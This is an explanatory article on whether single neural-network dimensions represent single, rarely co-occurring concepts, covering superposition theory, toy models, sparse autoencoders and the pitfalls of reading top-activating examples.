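# Whether single dimensions of neural activity stand for single, rarely co-occurring concepts, in language models and elsewhere

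## What it means for one dimension to stand for one concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a list of numbers. It transforms that list layer by layer to produce an output, such as a label for the photograph or a prediction of the next word. The numbers are called activations. Each position in the list is a dimension, or coordinate, and its value depends on the input. Training determines how the network computes these values, and engineers don't assign a meaning to any position.

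Some individual units in neural networks seem to stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, match a clear visual property such as a curve. Other units fit no single description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. It also mentions a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

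### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" as an example. Training may spread a feature over many dimensions in fixed proportions instead of keeping it in one. Those proportions define a direction, which is a weighted combination of dimensions. If a layer has two dimensions and French text raises both values by the same amount, the direction for French is (0.71, 0.71). To measure how strongly the feature is present in an input, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products, which is called taking the inner product. If French text raised only the first value, the direction would be (1, 0) and the feature would coincide with a single dimension.

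In symbols, the list of activations is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is the strength of a feature in the input and each w is that feature's direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks come close to this form, and most work on the subject assumes it.

There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and write with one in mind, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. This definition is convenient, but it assumes that single neurons stand for single concepts once a network has enough neurons, which is part of what we want to find out.

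### Why a neuron is more than a coordinate

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the stream as the sum of the token's initial list of numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers add information from other tokens to the stream. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which work on each token separately. An MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. A second matrix then shrinks the result to the length of the stream, and the MLP adds it to the stream.

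The nonlinear function makes single dimensions different from other directions in the space. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Applied to the pair (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes along which the function acts. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and use the word neuron only for dimensions in such a basis.

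A language model's architecture gives no reason to expect any one coordinate of its residual stream to stand for a concept. Each layer multiplies the stream r by a matrix W, and Wr = (WR⁻¹)(Rr) for any rotation R. Rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it therefore gives a network with the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. (A normalising step at the entrance of each layer makes the network depend slightly on the axes.) If coordinate 517 tracked French text in the original network, coordinate 517 in the rotated one would track a mixture of many things.

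Training can still make some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values, whereas a stream without preferred axes should spread any large feature thinly over all of them. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed essentially as well as those without the rotation, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. By elimination, they suspected Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a language model trained with SGD, a simpler algorithm, shows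 no preferred axes in its stream. These experiments explain why some coordinates stand out, but not whether those coordinates correspond to any concept.

Even where a privileged basis exists, features are often spread across several neurons, so a single neuron may not stand for a single concept. There is some evidence, though, that the choice of basis matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, for small sets of units that are enough to make a verb agree with its subject when all other units are held at their average values. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP outputs, which are the same layer's results after its last matrix has mixed them. The researchers hypothesize that the nonlinear function causes this difference. The result is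 a good reason to look at neurons before other coordinates, though many neurons in a small set may still respond to several things.

### Selectivity, exclusivity and independence

The idea that single dimensions stand for single, rarely co-occurring concepts bundles together three claims.

Selectivity is the claim that a dimension responds to one concept and nothing else.

Exclusivity, the claim that concepts rarely occur together, has two senses. Between dimensions, it means that two dimensions share top-activating contexts (the inputs on which each reaches its highest values) less often than chance predicts. Within a polysemantic dimension, it means that the different concepts that activate it rarely occur in the same input.

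Independence is the claim that feature directions do not overlap and that the values of different dimensions are uncorrelated across inputs.

A small invented example shows how the claims come apart. In the table, 1 marks an active dimension and 0 an inactive one.

| Input | French | Legal text | Cats and cars | Korean and DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Le locataire verse le loyer le premier du mois." (from a French contract) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
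| "Faites fondre le beurre à feu doux." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The tenant shall pay the rent monthly." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The cat is asleep on the sofa." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The car failed its inspection." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "내일은 비가 온다." (Korean: it will rain tomorrow) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GATTACAGGCTA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "The match ended in a draw." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The French dimension and the legal dimension are perfectly selective, so they must both be active on the French contract, which is both French and legal text. Each is active on two of the eight inputs, so we would expect 8 × ¼ × ¼ = ½ an overlap by chance, and the table has one. The cats-and-cars dimension and the Korean-and-DNA dimension are not selective at all, yet they are never active on the same input. The two concepts within each of these dimensions are also exclusive, because no input mentions both a cat and a car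 or mixes Korean with DNA.

Whether two concepts occur together depends on the data. Some contracts are written in French, so accurate detectors for French and for legal text will both be active on them. A network could avoid this overlap only by letting one dimension miss part of its concept or by dividing the concepts differently, for instance into French legal text, other French text and other legal text.

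Independence needs more care because overlap and correlation concern different objects. Two feature directions overlap, or are non-orthogonal, when their inner product is not zero. Single dimensions never overlap, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles by definition. But suppose a network represents French along (1, 0) and legal text along (0.6, 0.8). An English lease then gives a reading of 0.6 along the French direction, when the correct reading is 0. Networks may have such errors because overlap lets them represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition.

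Dimensions at right angles can still be correlated, because correlation depends on how their values vary together across a set of inputs. In the table, the correlation is +⅓ between the French and legal columns and −⅓ between the two polysemantic columns.

Neither kind of independence guarantees selectivity. In the simplest case, given by Shi and colleagues, two features lie along the axes of two neurons, and the pair of directions is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, though the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, the neurons are also uncorrelated, so measuring correlation alone would not reveal that both are polysemantic.

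Two dimensions that are either on or off are negatively correlated exactly when they are on together less often than chance, so they cannot be both exclusive and uncorrelated. If each is on for a fraction p of inputs and they are never on together, their correlation is −p/(1−p). This is −⅓ at the table's rate of one in four, but only about −0.001 when each is on for one input in a thousand, so the conflict hardly matters for rare concepts. Exclusivity is hard to test at that lower rate, however, because even independent dimensions would be on together only about once per million inputs. A researcher who checks ten thousand inputs and finds no coincidences has learned almost nothing about exclusivity.

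A related term is "disentangled", which describes a representation in which each dimension carries only one factor of variation. One dimension might track an object's size and another its colour. Disentanglement is a form of selectivity but does not involve exclusivity, since every object has both a size and a colour.

### Precision and recall

Dimensions in trained networks don't match concepts neatly, so we need a way to measure their selectivity. A detector for a concept is a dimension or direction that is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. Its precision is the share of inputs activating it that contain the concept, and its recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passages are French, and a dimension is active on 180 passages, 150 of them French. Its precision is 150/180, or 83%, and its recall is 150/200,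 or 75%. It is easy to raise one figure by lowering the other. For example, a dimension active on every passage has a recall of 100% but a precision of 2%.

In the table, the cats-and-cars dimension has perfect recall and 50% precision for cats, but 100% precision for the joint concept "cat or car". Any polysemantic dimension can pass as a perfect detector if we can invent a concept to fit it, so the concept has to make sense apart from the dimension. Conversely, someone who sees a unit respond to banknotes, cowrie shells and cigarettes traded in a prison may call it polysemantic because they didn't think of money.

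The figures also depend on how active a dimension must be to count as active. Bricken and colleagues examined a unit for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data and 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. This precision was only 25% where the unit was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active, so looking only at the top examples would have overstated it. The unit's recall was also incomplete. In five of the sampled examples, it was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", and a different Arabic-script unit was active in exactly those places.

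### Sparse autoencoders

The Arabic-script unit is a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations, rather than a neuron of the language model itself. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies ReLU. This produces the latents, a list of numbers usually much longer than the list of activations. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations as a sum of directions, one for each latent, weighted by the latents' values. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the latents' values, so that most latents are zero on any one input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents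 were active on a token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The penalty limits total activity but doesn't prevent any particular pair of latents from being active together, so two latents for concepts that often coincide can both be active on the same token. Training also doesn't guarantee that latents are selective. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and a claim that it detects a concept needs the same evidence of precision and recall as a claim about a neuron.

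## Theory: overlapping directions, correlated dimensions and concepts that share

### Rotated features

Rotating two features by 45 degrees, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, makes both neurons polysemantic while the feature directions stay orthogonal. To see how much selectivity the neurons lose, suppose that the features are independent and that each is present (value 1) on 10% of inputs and absent (value 0) on the rest. Before the rotation, each neuron has a precision of 100% for its feature. Afterwards, the activations are

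h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

The second neuron is now active on the 19% of inputs that contain either feature, and its precision for the first feature falls to 53%.

The covariance of the two neurons is half the difference between the variances of the two features, so the neurons are uncorrelated here only because those variances are equal. If the first feature were present on half of all inputs and the second still on 10%, the same rotation would give the neurons a correlation of 0.47, even though the features would still be independent. Even when the neurons are uncorrelated, they are not independent, because whenever h₂ is 1.41, both features are present and h₁ is 0.

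So polysemantic neurons are not evidence that feature directions overlap, and they can arise even in networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition without mentioning neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps at least one other and some decoder (a function that computes feature values from the activations) recovers every feature to within a stated error. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. Usage varies, though. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that orthogonal features off the axes leave neurons polysemantic, then uses "more monosemantic" to mean "less superposed". We can't infer from that use of the term whether any single neuron became more selective.

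### Correlated readings

Let v₁ and v₂ be the weights with which we read two directions, and let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entry in row a and column b is the covariance of dimensions a and b. The covariance of the two readings is

v₁ᵀ S v₂.

For two single dimensions, this formula gives one entry of S. The overlap of the weights, v₁ᵀv₂, doesn't involve S, so either quantity can be zero when the other isn't. Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their readings have a covariance of 0.5. The readings from (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) have a covariance of 0, although the cosine of the weights (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) is −0.45.

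Readings along two directions can be correlated because the features are correlated or because the directions overlap. If the features have covariance matrix C and the columns of W are their directions, then S = WCWᵀ. With orthogonal directions of equal length, the readings are correlated only if the features are. With overlapping directions, even independent features give correlated readings. In the earlier example, the directions were (1, 0) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for legal text. If the two features are independent with equal variance, the readings along these directions are f₁ + 0.6f₂ and 0.6f₁ + f₂, and their correlation is 0.88. If the features had a correlation of −0.88, the two effects would cancel and the readings would be uncorrelated, so one can't tell from the readings' correlation alone whether the features are correlated or their directions overlap.

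The overlap between directions also depends on the coordinates used for the layer. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to the activations, just as they can undo a rotation. Unlike a rotation, such a matrix may stretch or shear the space and so change angles. Cain inserted matrices of this kind before the last layer of a small network trained on images of digits. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between the activations for pairs of inputs changed by 0.13 on average. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average change was 0.05. These experiments measured angles between the activations for different inputs rather than between feature directions, but the same algebra applies to both.

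A suitable D would make the French and legal directions perpendicular, so their overlap of 0.6 depends partly on the choice of coordinates. But no D can make three directions in a plane all perpendicular to one another, so some overlap remains in any coordinates when there are more features than dimensions. Changing coordinates does not alter the correlation between two readings, provided the weights change to match, because the readings stay the same. One choice of D, called whitening, turns S into the identity matrix. In those coordinates the covariance of two readings equals the inner product of their weights, so the readings are uncorrelated exactly when the weights are perpendicular.

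### Cross-talk

When a decoder reads feature i with weights vᵢ, the result is

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ,

where ξ is whatever part of the activations the features don't account for. The first term is the signal and the sum is cross-talk. Overlapping feature directions produce cross-talk only if the weights pick it up. Reading French with the weights (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0) gives 1 for French text and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for an English lease. The price is more noise. If ξ has equal, uncorrelated variance in both dimensions, these longer weights raise the noise variance by 56%.

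This remedy no longer works when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues give lower bounds on the error for d features with unit-length directions in m dimensions, assuming uncorrelated features of equal variance and no noise. If the decoder uses each feature's own direction as its weights, the average squared error is at least (d − m)/m times a feature's variance. With the best possible weights, it is still at least (d − m)/d times the variance. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, these bounds are 9 and 0.9 times the variance. The error can be this large even when every pair of directions has an overlap of only about 0.03, because each reading adds up small contributions from the 9,999 other features.

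Those contributions stay small when features are rarely active. Suppose no two directions overlap by more than 0.05, and at most five features are active on any input, with values of at most 1. Cross-talk is then at most 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 separates a feature at full strength from an absent one. The five can be any features, even ones that always occur together, so this kind of sharing requires only that few features are active at once.

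Correlations among the interfering features affect the size of the error. If 100 features of variance 1 each have an overlap of 0.03 with the one we want, their cross-talk has a variance of 0.09 when they are independent and 9 when they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, the contributions would cancel if half of the overlaps were −0.03 instead.

### When two concepts can share one dimension

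Mutual exclusion matters more when the overlap is strong. Consider two binary features, each present with probability p and both present with probability q, stored in opposite directions along a single dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂.

A decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only the first is present, h is 1 and the decoder returns 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the decoder returns 0 and 1. If neither is present, it returns two zeros. These outputs are all correct. When both are present, they cancel, and the decoder again returns two zeros instead of two ones, for a squared error of 2. This happens with probability q, so the expected squared error is 2q.

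Alternatively, the dimension can represent only the first feature, with the second always read as zero. This gives an error of 1 whenever the second feature is present, or p on average. Sharing the dimension gives a smaller error when q < p/2. Since q/p is the probability that one feature is present given that the other is, each feature must then be absent more than half of the time when the other is present.

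Shi and colleagues work out the case of independent features, where q = p² and the condition becomes p < ½. Rare independent features seldom coincide, so in this case rare features are also nearly exclusive. The table varies rarity and exclusivity separately and adds two other ways of using the dimension. Entries after the first three columns are expected squared errors.

| Features | p | q | Opposite directions | Store one, read the other as 0 | Store one, predict the other | Store the sum |
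|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, exclusive | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Common, independent | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Rare, independent | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Rare, often together | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.01 |

How well two concepts can share strongly overlapping directions depends on how often they occur together, and rarity helps only by limiting that. Two concepts that each appear in 30% of inputs can share a dimension without any error if they never coincide, while two that each appear in only 5% are poor candidates for sharing if they coincide in 4% of inputs. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) likewise proposes mutual exclusiveness as a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity.

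Reading the dropped feature as zero is a weak baseline, since the stored feature may carry information about it. A better decoder returns the dropped feature's average value given the stored one, which is q/p when the stored feature is present and (p − q)/(1 − p) when it is absent. The error is then p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features, so strong association and strong exclusion both reduce it. For the rare pair that often occurs together, the error falls from 0.05 to 0.018, which makes sharing in opposite directions even worse by comparison. For the common exclusive pair, it falls from 0.3 to 0.17, but sharing still has no error. For independent features, sharing now beats dropping one only when p < ⅓, rather than p < ½.

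For a fair comparison, the decoder for opposite directions should be improved too. When h is 0, both features may be present, so the best decoder returns a small positive value for each. If both schemes use their best decoders, opposite directions do better than a dedicated dimension for independent features at every p except ½, where the two tie. A threshold such as p < ½ therefore depends as much on the decoder as on the features.

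Features that often occur together can share a dimension by pointing the same way. If h = f₁ + f₂ and the decoder returns h/2 for each feature, its output is exact when both or neither are present and off by ½ on each when only one is. The expected error is p − q, which is lower than that of the better baseline whenever the features are positively correlated, and lower than that of opposite directions whenever q > p/3. The network then detects the pair well but the individual features poorly.

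Opposite directions help a linear decoder much less than a ReLU decoder. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder accounts for. For independent features, the ReLU decoder's R² approaches 1 as p shrinks, but no linear decoder exceeds ½ at any p. More generally, the linear limit is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.71 for the common exclusive pair. A feature may therefore still be present when a linear decoder recovers it poorly.

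### Three directions in a plane

Three features fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. When one feature is active with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU removes the negative readings, and recovery is exact. When two features are active with value 1, their readings are ½ each and the third is −1, so ReLU leaves the right pair at half strength. When all three are active with value 1, the directions add up to zero, so the activations are identical to those for an empty input and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

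The ReLU decoder partly causes the half-strength readings. The activations determine the three values up to a common amount added to all of them. If the three features never all occur together, a different decoder can subtract that amount and recover any pair exactly. Under that condition, three concepts can share the plane even if any two of them sometimes occur together. Counting only pairwise co-occurrences would miss the distinction between two concepts occurring together and all three doing so.

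### Neurons that cannot go negative

Two concepts can use opposite directions of one dimension only if that dimension can take both positive and negative values. A coordinate of the residual stream can, but a neuron's output after ReLU is never negative. If such a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its output is positive for both, and a decoder needs other neurons to tell them apart.

Four neurons can represent six mutually exclusive concepts if each concept is assigned a different pair of neurons. When a concept is present, both of its neurons take the value 1 and the other two take the value 0. Adding the values of a concept's two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU gives 1 for the concept that is present and 0 for the other five. Each neuron responds to three unrelated concepts, so if they are equally frequent, its precision for each is only 33%. If two concepts with no neuron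 in common occur together, all four neurons take the value 1 and all six concepts appear to be present.

In this construction, concepts that share a neuron never occur together, but any two neurons are active together more often than chance would predict. If each concept occurs on 1% of inputs, each neuron is active on 3%, so two independent neurons would both be active on 0.09%. Here, any two neurons are both active on 1% of inputs, about 11 times as often, because each pair encodes one of the concepts. Finding that two neurons are active in many of the same contexts therefore doesn't rule out mutually exclusive concepts.

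### What small networks learn

The arrangements described so far are possible, but training may not find them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested this with networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists of n feature values, each equal to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list x to m dimensions, h = Wx, and rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of constants. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to each feature. Because W both stores and reads the features, its columns are the feature directions.

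When the network had two dimensions for five features and the features were never zero, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions (antipodal pairs). When they were zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A comparison network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

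Splitting the error by the number of active features explains the effect of sparsity. With 20 features, each active 1% of the time, about 17% of inputs contain exactly one feature and under 2% contain more. Inputs with a single feature account for most of the error, and on those inputs negative cross-talk adds no error because ReLU removes it. The pentagon also has some positive cross-talk between neighbours. The trained networks removed this with a slightly negative b and compensated with longer directions.

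Elhage and colleagues measured how much features share dimensions by giving each feature a dimensionality score. The score is the squared length of the feature's vector divided by the sum of the squared projections of all feature vectors onto its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, a member of an antipodal pair ½ and a member of the triangle ⅔. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, and antipodal pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also finds antipodal pairs in a toy network, with cosines of about −0.9998. A sparse autoencoder trained on that network represented one such pair with a single latent. Ignoring sign, the latent lined up almost perfectly with both features, but it was active on every sample of one feature and on no sample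 of the other. A latent can therefore closely match a feature's direction, apart from sign, without detecting that feature.

In the experiments most relevant to exclusivity, Elhage and colleagues varied which features occur together. They used correlated sets, in which all features are active or inactive together, and anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the directions for an anticorrelated pair were opposite, and those for a correlated pair were orthogonal. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the pairs could not all be orthogonal to one another, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features each, features within a set were nearly orthogonal, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets.

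The network merged correlated features when they were also frequent. With three correlated pairs, all six features stayed distinct while each was active on less than about 5% of inputs. Above that rate, pairs began to collapse into the single direction (a + b)/√2, the sum arrangement from the table, and all three had collapsed by about 25%. According to Shi and colleagues, an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment with the 2022 paper, shows that even independent features can settle close to this arrangement when both are important and often active.

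These results depend on the data and on the objective, which rewards reconstructing every feature. Shi and colleagues also review a model by Scherlis and colleagues that has a quadratic objective and independent features. In that model, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variance comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. A binary feature meets this condition if it is present on less than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%, which differs from the thresholds above.

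The compressed layer in the main 2022 experiments also applies no nonlinear function, so it has no preferred axes. These experiments show which concepts share a subspace, but not which concepts a given neuron would respond to. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be partly specific to their toy model.

### Groups of features that interfere

Antipodal pairs and triangles can occupy separate dimensions of the same space. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Features interfere only with others in their own group.

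They find such groups from the weights by analysing the matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator. Unlike a table of pairwise overlaps, F doesn't depend on the order of the features. Each eigenspace of F is a subspace that F stretches by a single factor. In the example, F stretches the axis by 2 and the plane by 1.5. The inverses of these factors, ½ and ⅔, are the dimensionality scores from the toy models. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, S is a multiple of F, so the same analysis describes how the activations vary.

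Features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere, and features in the same eigenspace don't always interfere either. For example, when two antipodal pairs lie on perpendicular axes, F scales every direction in their plane by the same factor. The plane is therefore a single eigenspace, even though the two pairs are orthogonal and don't interfere with each other. The paper proves that each feature settles into a single eigenspace when the toy network uses its whole capacity. The paper's tools apply to any weight matrix, but this proof doesn't cover trained language models.

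Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for sharing. Interference is incidental when unrelated concepts, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely coincide. It is structural when the shared space expresses a relationship, such as the circular order of the days of the week. The two can overlap, because related concepts can also be mutually exclusive. In rock-paper-scissors, which the paper uses as an example of structural interference, a single throw can't be both rock and paper. So concepts that share dimensions and never occur together may still be related.

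### Correlated words

Real text contains far richer correlations than pairs that always or never occur together. Prieto and colleagues kept the 2022 network but trained it on word lists from Wikipedia. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training samples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in them. The features were known exactly, as in the toy models, but their correlations came from real text.

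In this network, the reading for word i before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ.

The sum can help when the words are correlated, although it is usually treated as noise. Suppose two words always appear together and share one vector of length 0.71. When both are present, each contributes ½ to its own reading and ½ to the other's, so both readings are correctly 1. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. If the feature values vary within a space of no more than m dimensions, a linear network can rebuild all of them perfectly, and the interference on each word is proportional to the word's own value. The covariance of text only approximately meets this condition, so the ReLU still has some harmful interference to remove.

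Using correlations also takes smaller weights than filtering out interference. Filtering requires a direction of about length 1 for every represented feature, so the squared lengths sum to roughly the number of those features. In the linear solution, they sum to only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference, especially when m is small.

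In a synthetic test with 12 features, correlated in a circle like the months of the year, the network switched between the two strategies depending on its number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, it placed the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs and relied on the ReLU. With 12, each feature had its own direction.

The word networks showed similar changes. At 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle that matched how often they appeared together in the text. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. The cap of ½ for two independent features in one dimension doesn't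 apply to correlated features.

A detector for a single word can depend on the surrounding words for part of its accuracy. The R² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was above 0.5 on held-out text, but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the samples containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reading. "Christmas" read only 0.2 on its own, against a target of 1, and the rest came from words such as "December". The ReLU and a negative constant kept "Christmas" from reading as present when related words appeared without it, but also made its readings weak in unusual contexts. Such a detector would lose recall on text that lacks the words that usually appear with the word it detects.

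One network could use both strategies. With 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The remaining words, just over half of the vocabulary, fell into neither group. The network may still have encoded some information about them, since even words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters by meaning. The fact that a word sits near related words is therefore weak evidence that a network represents it accurately.

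These findings differ from those of the 2022 toy models, where correlated features tended to be at right angles. Much of the difference comes from the data. In the earlier correlated sets, features became active together but took unrelated values, so merging two of them lost a lot of information. The word features take only the values 0 and 1, and many words share a few broad patterns of co-occurrence. The available space also matters, since the 2022 networks put correlated features side by side when they couldn't keep them orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full account of when each strategy dominates, and their main experiments reward remembering words rather than predicting text. They found the same clusters and circles in the residual stream of a two-layer transformer, but had trained it to list the words it had already seen.

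Geometry of this kind can also appear without correlation in the inputs. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs drawn from 1,000 American cities. No pair appeared twice, and the cities were uncorrelated, yet a linear decoder correctly recovered map coordinates from the activations, even for held-out cities. The intact network was 98% accurate. Accuracy was 93% when only the subspace for those coordinates was kept, and 22% when that subspace was removed. Seattle and Portland would have similar activations in such a network because they are close on the map, even if they never appeared in the same input.

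## Reading top-activating examples: what they show and where they mislead

Researchers usually work out what a dimension responds to from its top-activating examples. They run a large collection of texts through the model and record the dimension's values. A transformer gives one value per token, so they rank either individual tokens or whole texts, scoring each text by a single number such as its mean or highest value. They then read the top ten or twenty and name what those have in common. With labelled images, researchers can compare a dimension with each label automatically, but with text they mostly have to find the name themselves.

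If the top ten sentences are all French, the dimension probably has high precision for French at its highest values. The list doesn't show recall, since other French sentences may rank near the bottom, and it shows little about precision at ordinary values. The list also depends on the corpus. A perfect detector of Korean still has ten top sentences in a corpus of English novels, and those may share an accidental property, such as unusual punctuation.

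### One coordinate in four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how much top-activating examples depend on the corpus. BERT is an early transformer from Google that places a marker at the start of each text. Its final layer represents this marker as 768 numbers, which researchers often use to summarize the whole sentence. The team calls these numbers neurons, but they are closer to coordinates of the residual stream. The team computed them for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

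Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in three of these corpora, but a different one in each. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie or a business card.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or chosen at random.

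| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Patterns were about as common for random directions as for coordinates, so finding one is no evidence that a coordinate has a special meaning. (With samples this small, the difference between 80% and 82% could easily be chance.)

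Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and share a topic. The four corpora also occupy separate regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. So the sentences furthest along a given direction tend to have a different topic in each corpus. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, with averages from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set.

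The study suggests that coherent top-activating examples from one corpus are weak evidence that a dimension detects one concept, but it doesn't rule out that some dimensions do. There was little reason to expect the coordinates it examined to line up with features, and MLP neurons may behave differently. The study also covered only one model and mainly its last layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

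Different patterns in different corpora are also weaker evidence of polysemanticity than they seem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the corpora in pairs for every coordinate and found that the ranges of the top ten values overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus had a higher value than every top-ten sentence from the other. In those cases, the pattern in the lower-scoring corpus may just be the closest match available there, like the top English sentences for a detector of Korean.

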